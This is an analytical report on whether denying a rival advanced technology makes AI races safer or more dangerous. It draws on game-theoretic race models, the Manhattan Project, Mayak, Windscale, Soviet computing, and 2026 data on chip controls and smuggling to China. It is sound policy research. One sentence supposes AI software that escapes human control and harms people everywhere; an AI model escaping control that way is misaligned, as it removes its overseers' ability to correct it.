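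Denial can therefore make a capable rival more reckless, by keeping it at a level where taking risks is to its advantage. The leader may also become less careful. Stafford and colleagues point out that the leader sometimes has reason to deploy a riskier version of its AI, to end the race before the trailing state causes a disaster.

The pattern held when the model included more than two states, and it was much the same when the third level of knowledge was no safer than the others. With three states, the race was sometimes safer when two states led and one trailed than when all three were tied or one led alone.

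Making the technology safer sometimes raised the total risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, states waited or used safer versions when full deployment carried a risk above about 20%, but deployed fully at every stage when the risk was below about 17%. A leader that shares safety research with a hostile rival could therefore encourage it to deploy technology it would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues found this less likely when enmity was high, because very hostile states were already willing to deploy their most dangerous versions.

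Stafford and colleagues also considered whether other countries should try to change the gap between two great powers. In their model, when the trailing state is ready to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the trailing state gives up. But the researchers warn against "an overly general interpretation of these results". They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying an especially risky technology. In their view, the model is useful for identifying dangerous moments, when governments should consider every option.

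The warning is sensible, because a government trying to choose the safest gap would have to know how hostile its rival is and how well the rival's inferior technology would work. A government that tried to make a capable rival hopeless and fell short would leave the rival frustrated instead. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that the size of the gap can also determine whether a deal to share technology prevents a race.

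### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their peer-reviewed model has two states, each with a score equal to its capability minus its safety level. The odds that one state beats the other are

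**exp(m × the difference between their scores)**

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state has a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 73% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

When two equally capable states know each other's capabilities, the equations reduce to a safety level of 2/(me), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The more decisive the race, the less careful the states are. When the states are unequal, the lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so a lead of 0.3 offsets 30% of the disadvantage of taking complete precautions. At an enmity of 0.9, solving the equations for unequal states gives the following risks of disaster:

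| Decisiveness (m) | No lead | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 78% | 68% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% | 33% |

A wider lead is safer in every row, but how much safer depends on how decisive the race is. Increasing the lead from 0 to 0.3 cuts the risk by 33 percentage points when the higher score always wins, but by only 6 points when m is 5. In an unpredictable race, a leader would gain more safety by making the race less decisive, if it could, than by modestly increasing its lead.

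Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to rise as a technology matures and researchers become surer of what will work. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States was certain enough to forecast how long the work would take, and it then spent heavily on the project. In 1945, it went ahead with the first test although some scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but not perfectly, because the scientists had calculated that such a disaster was very unlikely.

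The danger depends on how decisive officials believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase that danger.

### What the rivals know about each other

A lead affects a rival's behaviour only if the rival has some idea of its size. Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge could make a race more dangerous. They modelled two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the average risk of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, the risk rises to 42%, because teams that discover they are close start to undercut each other on precautions.

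Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this last step depends on how decisive the race is. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, sharing knowledge of capabilities raised the average risk when decisiveness (m) was above about 6 and lowered it when m was smaller. Under secrecy, a weak state keeps cutting corners in the hope that its rival is weak too. Once it knows that it is far behind, it sees that cutting corners would gain it little.

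A leader that hides its progress to protect its lead may lose some of the safety the lead could have brought, because a trailing state cannot be discouraged by a gap it does not know about. But revealing that the gap is small could start the scramble the leader fears, so openness is safest for a leader that is far ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two American reactions to Soviet technology in the 1950s. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The gap was small and everyone could see it. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, revived the delayed American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December.

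The Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept its real capabilities secret. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had pursued a risky programme because it believed it was behind.

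The missile case supports the model only weakly. The United States kept building missiles after discovering that it was well ahead, and had built more than 1,000 by 1965. The evidence is also about the speed and size of the build-up, with little on whether engineers or officers took fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, which is a much easier test than predicting cases they had not seen.

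### When distant followers give up

In these models, a state saves no money by abandoning the race. Economists' models of patent races differ because research is expensive and a firm with poor prospects can stop paying for it.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with a model of two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with experience. One firm could pursue the patent profitably alone, but both would expect to lose money if both continued to the end. In this model, if one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

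The follower's decision to drop out is surprising, because it might have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery. But if both firms stay in, the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against an active rival, and from then on it will never leave. The follower will still expect a loss at that point, so it will have to leave. Since the follower can foresee this, it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

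The result changes when the follower can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues divided the research into two stages, so a less experienced firm could get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, which gave followers a reason to stay in the race. Followers also had a reason to stay if firms saw each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower could overtake before the leader reacted. In such races, firms that were nearly level competed hard, and those far enough behind dropped out.

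Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader made a greater effort than the follower, and that efforts increased gradually as the gap closed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, obtained similar results in a two-stage race. If states behaved like these firms, denial would reduce the trailing state's effort, and the leader could reduce its own.

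Participants in laboratory experiments have not followed the theory closely. Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002). Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. The evidence for intense competition between equals is somewhat better. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which average effort was highest when the players were tied.

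A bigger problem with applying the result to states is that the follower in Fudenberg and colleagues' model gives up only because the prize is too small to cover two competitors' costs. If the prize were large enough for both to expect a profit, the follower would stay in no matter how large the leader's head start. A government that expects the winner in AI to dominate the world may think almost any research budget is worth paying. The patent models therefore fit a contest for ordinary commercial products much better than one for a decisive strategic advantage.

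A state that has given up on winning may still deploy older systems carelessly. This differs from a patent race, where a firm that drops out is harmless because the race carries no risk of disaster.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is partly about what a trailing state can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can do harm only by overtaking the leader, and a wide lead makes that not worth attempting. Stafford and colleagues' model lets it deploy an inferior version at any time, in the hope that it works. The second model seems closer to AI, since a government can deploy an unreliable system without having the best one in the world.

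But a wider lead can reduce the risk even when the trailing state still has a chance of winning, as it did in the examples above from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The leader became more careful as its lead grew, and it also won more often.

The models differ more in how they treat a tie. In *Racing to the Precipice*, either of two tied teams can guarantee a win by giving up a little safety. In the three-level example with an enmity of 0.9 and a 3% chance of success from behind, a tied state that switches from partial to full deployment raises its risk of disaster from 1% to 11%, while its chance of success when it goes first rises only from 13% to 14%. Switching also lets it go first, but that isn't enough to make the switch worthwhile. Whether a close AI race is dangerous therefore depends on how much a developer gains by skipping precautions.

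The basic pattern depends less on who bears the risk. When Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, a capable, hostile trailing state still gambled, but the leader no longer had a reason to hurry to prevent its rival's disaster.

Who causes the risk matters more. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a state that loses the race can also cause an AI accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues counted the loser's precautions too, the danger rose. In one case, states did not know their capabilities, enmity was 0.9 and the loser's precautions mattered as much as the winner's. Each state's safety was then 55% of what it would have been if only the winner's precautions had mattered, assuming that states were not already taking full precautions. Safety fell because each state bore the full burden of its own caution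 but received only part of the benefit. Models that ignore the loser will therefore make denial look safer than it is if the rival keeps running dangerous experiments after falling behind.

All three models that include disasters also hold each state's effort fixed, so a trailing state cannot double its budget when the gap widens or give up to save money. Stafford and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that states usually find it hard to turn large extra resources into faster research. That is less convincing for AI, where a government can spend extra money on chips, power stations and chip factories. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if trailing states could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak just before they did, when a little more progress could still keep them in the race. If so, a leader trying to make a close rival give up would first have to get through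 the most dangerous part of the race.

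## What happened when states were denied nuclear weapons and computers

The United States withheld its nuclear secrets from the Soviet Union and then from Britain, and both built bombs in a hurry. The Soviet Union also spent four decades building computers under a Western embargo. Haste led to serious carelessness in the nuclear programmes. But denial was not the main reason either country wanted the bomb, and the United States had also taken dangerous shortcuts when no other country was denying it technology.

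### The Manhattan Project

Withholding a resource can encourage a race by revealing that the resource matters. The United States began work on the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The Americans could still get ore from Canada and the Belgian Congo, but the halt in sales suggested to them that Germany was interested in a bomb.

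Germany had made much less progress toward a bomb than the Americans feared. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German research continued on a small scale. The Allies got good evidence of this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project around that time, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

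The United States pressed on with its atomic bomb project despite some scientists' worry that it might ignite the atmosphere, partly because of uncertainty about German progress, according to Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of the model they later published. That uncertainty may explain the risks taken in 1943, but not those taken in summer 1945. The paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear-war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

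By then the project had other reasons to hurry. The war with Japan continued, the government had spent almost $2 billion, and some officials wanted a working bomb before they negotiated with Stalin. Dangerous habits continued after the war. Six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell open around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he also received a fatal dose.

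The case is evidence about fear of a rival rather than about denial, because nobody had denied the United States anything it needed. The United States overestimated its rival and continued its own program after learning of the error, as it later did with Soviet missiles.

### The Soviet bomb and Mayak

The Soviet bomb programme began before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) made American nuclear secrecy permanent. Stalin's government restarted uranium research in September 1942, almost four years before President Truman signed the act. Stalin turned the research into a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. He would probably have wanted his own bomb however open the Americans had been.

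Wartime secrecy may have helped to start the Soviet bomb programme. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission. In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that their papers had disappeared from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. It is unclear how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British bomb project.

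The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium ore, and some Americans proposed bombing Soviet nuclear plants before they could produce a weapon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet troops had seized roughly 100 tonnes of uranium in Germany, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb. Spying let Soviet scientists first test a design they knew worked, instead of their own, which was lighter and more powerful but unproven.

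Soviet officials were much less careful about how they produced the plutonium. They built the plant, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, its first reactor started in June 1948, and the plant had its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949 and had turned it into weapons-grade plutonium by August. Soviet authorities adopted general radiation safety standards in 1948, so they knew about the danger.

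In early 1949, corrosion damaged the reactor's fuel channels. Throwing the fuel away would have been safest, but there was not enough uranium for another load. Managers had workers pull the fuel out for reuse, and many of the workers received large doses of radiation. Western ore purchases were probably a minor cause of the shortage, since the Soviet Union had barely begun to mine its own uranium. If the purchases did contribute, this episode would be the most direct link between denial and danger in the Soviet case.

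Mayak also dumped radioactive waste in the Techa, a river that villagers downstream used for drinking water. In September 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed. This contaminated a large area, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years. The explosion came within two weeks of the fire at Windscale, a British plutonium plant, as Davies notes in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (2017).

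Historians generally blame haste for much of the early harm. Mayak began making plutonium before it could safely store all its waste, and its managers worked under Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, who made delay dangerous for them. Haste explains the explosion less well. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for eight years by then, and the immediate causes were poor maintenance and instruments that no longer showed how hot the waste tank was. Secrecy also protected the managers from criticism by the people they were harming.

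The United States released large amounts of radioactive material even when it was ahead of every other country, which is some evidence against the idea that being behind made the Soviet Union careless. Later official estimates suggest that the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State released roughly ten times as much radioactive iodine in 1945 alone as Windscale did in its fire. Soviet managers treated workers and neighbours considerably worse, but dictatorship explains that at least as well as denial does.

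### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

The McMahon Act affected Britain more than it affected the Soviet Union, because Britain had merged its bomb project with the American one in 1943. British scientists worked on the American weapon, and their government assumed that the Americans would keep sharing what it regarded as a joint discovery. The Act ended this cooperation. Britain built its own reactors and tested its own bomb in October 1952.

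*The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) dates the British programme from after the Act, but the government was already interested before then. Prime Minister Clement Attlee set up a cabinet committee on the subject in August 1945, and the chiefs of staff recommended acquiring nuclear weapons in July 1946, weeks before Truman signed the Act. William Penney, who led the design of the bomb, argued that Britain had to make one to count as a first-class power. Britain would therefore probably have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept helping. But the Act forced it to work alone, with less money and without the Americans' growing experience of reactors.

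Britain could not afford to try several methods at once, as the Americans had, and chose plutonium because it was cheaper than enriched uranium. It built two reactors, then called piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Each was a large block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. The Americans cooled their plutonium reactors with water, but Britain used air. According to Hampshire, the government realised that the site was too small to protect the public if a reactor's water supply failed. Air cooling also avoided a delay of about two years at the only suitable site for a water-cooled reactor. It seemed safer, but it would give a fire in the core a strong supply of air and a chimney to carry the smoke.

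Terence Price, a new recruit to the programme, calculated what would happen if fuel caught fire and proposed filters for the chimneys. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. John Cockcroft, who directed the government's nuclear research laboratory, eventually insisted on filters. Construction of the chimneys was already well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies".

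There is also direct evidence that managers were short of time. In 1950 they wanted to improve the first pile's output by trimming the cooling fins on its fuel cartridges. The timetable was too tight to send the cartridges back to the factory, so staff trimmed them at the pile. Lowry (2017) recounts this, drawing on a history by Lorna Arnold, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's official historian.

### Whether haste caused the Windscale fire

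The pressure grew after the United States tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb in March 1954. Sun writes that the test made Britain's atomic bomb look small and weakened Britain's hope of regaining influence in Washington. The British government wanted a hydrogen bomb and feared that an international nuclear test ban might take effect before it could finish one. The bomb required tritium, which Windscale had to make in piles designed only for plutonium. Engineers loaded the first pile with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, both highly flammable, and cut the cooling fins again to raise production. Staff warned that this was dangerous, but their superiors overruled them.

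The fire began during routine maintenance. Neutrons push atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as sudden heat. Windscale's operators periodically heated the pile to release this energy gradually. On 8 October 1957 they heated it a second time because the first heating seemed to have stopped working. Two days later they discovered that the fuel was burning. They turned up the fans, which made the fire worse, then tried carbon dioxide and finally water. The fire went out on 11 October after they shut off the air.

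Penney led the official inquiry, which interviewed 37 people in ten days. It concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, and had probably burst a uranium cartridge. It could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had started the fire instead. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inquiry found no evidence of the unauthorised experiments or secret weapons materials that some people had suspected. Arnold, who studied the government's files three decades later, thought the precise cause was still unclear.

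The hurry to make a hydrogen bomb was a direct cause of the fire if a lithium-magnesium cartridge started it. The hurry still contributed if the fire began in a uranium cartridge, because the changes to the fuel had made the pile hotter and moved its hot spots away from the thermometers. Arnold thought the accident had become inevitable. The French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur reaches a similar conclusion, blaming the schedule and the demands of the defence programme, along with shortages of staff, equipment and knowledge. Windscale was the programme's bottleneck, so any pause there would have delayed the rest of the work.

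Poor management was another cause. David Mosey, who worked in the Canadian nuclear industry for 30 years, found that Windscale's safety officers had no clearly defined responsibilities. The operators' only formal written guidance on how to release the stored energy was a memo of fewer than a hundred words, although the operation had already proved unreliable. A government could have corrected these problems without much delay.

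The evidence that pressure for weapons material contributed to the fire is therefore strong, but the evidence that the McMahon Act contributed is more indirect. The fire came eleven years after the Act, and Britain had by then chosen to build a hydrogen bomb. Denial contributed to that choice, because British leaders hoped that an impressive weapon would persuade the Americans to restore the partnership. It probably also left British engineers with less data on how graphite behaves in a reactor, although the Americans had warned them that stored energy could cause a fire.

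Britain's wish to end the denial also gave it a reason to hide the accident. Barnaby (1998) reports in *No stranger to fall-out*, an interview with Arnold, that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was about to renew nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the fire would help the Americans who opposed it. He kept Penney's report secret and published a shorter account that partly blamed the staff. The two countries signed their agreement in 1958. Barnaby writes that Britain's success with the hydrogen bomb had largely changed American minds, so the hurried programme achieved its diplomatic purpose.

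The fire led to reforms, including an independent nuclear inspectorate. But other countries could have learned more from it, and sooner, if the government had published the full report. A state that hopes to regain access to a technology may hide the accidents that its rivals most need to know about.

### Soviet computers under the Western embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, including advanced computers and, later, chipmaking equipment, and each government enforced the lists itself. CoCom lasted until 1994.

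Soviet engineers could design good computers. Sergei Lebedev's team had one working in Kyiv by 1951. His BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second, roughly a third of the speed of the best American machine of 1964.

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers that could run programs written for IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced three years earlier. Soviet and East European factories began to produce them in the early 1970s, by which time IBM was selling the next generation. The Soviet Union later copied American minicomputers and microprocessors too, using smuggled machines and Western designs collected by an intelligence service.

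The embargo was only one reason the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers. Soviet institutes had built many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs, and IBM-compatible machines would be able to run a huge stock of existing software. Western and Japanese companies that faced no embargo, including RCA, Amdahl and Fujitsu, also made IBM-compatible computers to take advantage of that software. But those companies could buy components and hire people who knew IBM's machines. Soviet engineers often had only a single example from which to work out how a machine was made, and they had to start again when IBM replaced that model.

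By the 1980s the Soviet Union was years behind in large computers and even further behind in personal computers, disk drives and mass-produced chips. CoCom probably contributed, especially by restricting the tools for making chips, because a factory can't work out how to mass-produce chips reliably just by examining one. But Soviet planners also rewarded factories for quantity more than quality, rival ministries kept their designs to themselves, and there was hardly any software industry. The American government approved the sale of some large computers in the 1970s, when relations were friendlier, and the gap did not close. However, these sales were too few to show what free trade would have done.

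Denial therefore seems to have left the Soviet Union further behind and made it rely more on copying, but the Soviet economy would have caused much of the gap anyway. The Soviet response also differs from what the models of races would suggest. The government accepted being several years behind with technology that others had tested, rather than giving up, as distant followers do in the patent-race models, or risking everything on an untested design. The case offers little evidence about safety, since computers of that period could not cause a disaster on the scale of Mayak.

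### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies release products that anyone can test, so a leader today knows much more about its rival than the Americans knew about Germany in 1943. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But these tests don't cover unreleased systems, so a government that wants a reason to hurry can still imagine that its rival has a secret lead, as the Americans did during the war.

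AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Even with Fuchs's design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build the reactors and produce the plutonium, whereas a state with enough chips can use stolen model weights at once. This could make denial less effective, but it could also make it less dangerous in one way, because a state that can copy has less need to gamble on its own untested ideas.

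Chips are a closer equivalent to plutonium, since a state cannot make them from the design alone. Chris McGuire, who helped run technology policy in the Biden White House, said on a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. This is the kind of bottleneck that hurt Soviet computing. The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, hoped that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, might become a model for AI negotiations.

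China's industry should be harder to hold back than the Soviet Union's was. Its AI companies compete for customers and can earn money from systems slightly behind the frontier, whereas a Soviet factory gained little by making a better computer. Customers may also reject unreliable products, which gives a private company a reason to be careful that Mayak's managers didn't have. But that reason is weak if the danger comes from a rare accident, or from a system the company uses only for its own research.

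Most of the harm from the nuclear accidents fell on the country that caused them. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that people in the United Kingdom received about 95% of the total radiation dose to Europeans' thyroids from the Windscale fire. Among people who had been young children near Windscale at the time, the study found 5 cases of thyroid cancer in those born in the more contaminated areas, a rate about a third lower than in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate elsewhere in the county to about one and a half times as high.

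British and Soviet officials accepted the dangers of Windscale and Mayak even though their own citizens would suffer most from an accident. An AI accident could be just as local, such as a hospital system failure, but software that spreads through networks or escapes human control could harm people everywhere. Fear of such a disaster might make a government more careful than Britain and the Soviet Union were, if its officials believed the danger was real. Otherwise they would have even less reason for caution, because some of the harm would fall on foreigners.

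## How far the chip controls have kept China behind

Four years after the first chip controls, China has a small fraction of America's compute, yet its companies release AI models about as good as the best American ones from four to eight months earlier. The size of the gap matters because, in the race models, a state with no realistic chance of winning behaves differently from one that could still win by taking risks. It is harder to establish how much of the gap comes from the controls.

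### The gap in released models

Researchers usually compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They rarely compare Chinese and American models directly, but the open-closed comparison is a fair substitute because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models and the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

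The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in October 2025.

Individual models can be further behind than the average. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The scores are imprecise, however. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 and overlaps the interval for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

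The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a larger gap. It estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, was about eight months behind the frontier. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. But private testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

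Hacking tests are especially relevant to a race between states because a government could use hacking ability as a weapon. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two Chinese models 70 short cyber tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best American models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as an American model from nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the attack.

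AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed. But two American models had made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those advances. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture, so the gap is not limited to hacking.

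### Unreleased models

These measures date a model from its release, but its developer has had it for some time by then. If American companies spend months testing a model or keep it for their own research, while Chinese companies publish their best models as soon as they are ready, the measures understate the American lead. If American companies became more cautious and held models back for longer, the measured gap would shrink even though Chinese companies had not caught up at all. The measures could also overstate the lead, since a Chinese company or the Chinese armed forces could have a better model than any they have made public. Outsiders have no reliable measure of either country's unreleased models.

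A lag measured in months can also obscure how far ahead the best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. But Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. After a jump like this, a trailing state may be only a few months behind an older American model and have little idea when it will match the new one.

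### The gap in compute

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second.

The difference in chip production is even greater. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Huawei accounts for most of the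 country's output.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Foreign companies make most of this memory, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of it. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The export controls also keep China from buying the machines that print the smallest transistors, so Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

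Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

American companies also have far more money. According to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. When Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

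Chinese models are only modestly behind American ones despite a huge gap in compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-5 five months earlier. The ratio is rough, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. A follower can save compute by adopting methods that others have shown to work. Chan also describes several techniques that Chinese companies use to train and run models with less compute, such as building a model so that only part of it is active for each word.

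Even when two countries have equally good models, compute limits how many copies each can run. A country with seven times the compute could put far more AI systems to work on research, hacking or military planning, an advantage that test scores don't measure.

### Smuggled chips

China's compute comes from several sources, which the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to add up in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates, in H100-equivalents:

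| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips that China bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached nearly the same figure by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models.

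Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with indictments and news reports, which together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted, and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. It also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China. The results are similar to ChinaTalk's, but this agreement is weak support because both relied partly on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security.

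About nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total comes from two cases. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company and that most of them continued to China. They gave a value only for the servers they say reached China in April and May 2025, which was $510 million.

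The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The Justice Department is investigating whether chips from Megaspeed reached China, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The firmest evidence in Epoch's list is a plea deal that covers far fewer chips, 1,776 H100s.

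The smuggling of AI chips into China is hard to deny, but estimates of its scale depend heavily on guesses about how much goes undetected. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress "It's a fact", according to Quartz. This contradicted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who used to insist that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026, Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Trade records support Kessler, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

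### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies had little need to break the law to use the best American chips. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that DeepSeek could legally have trained its V4 model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud.

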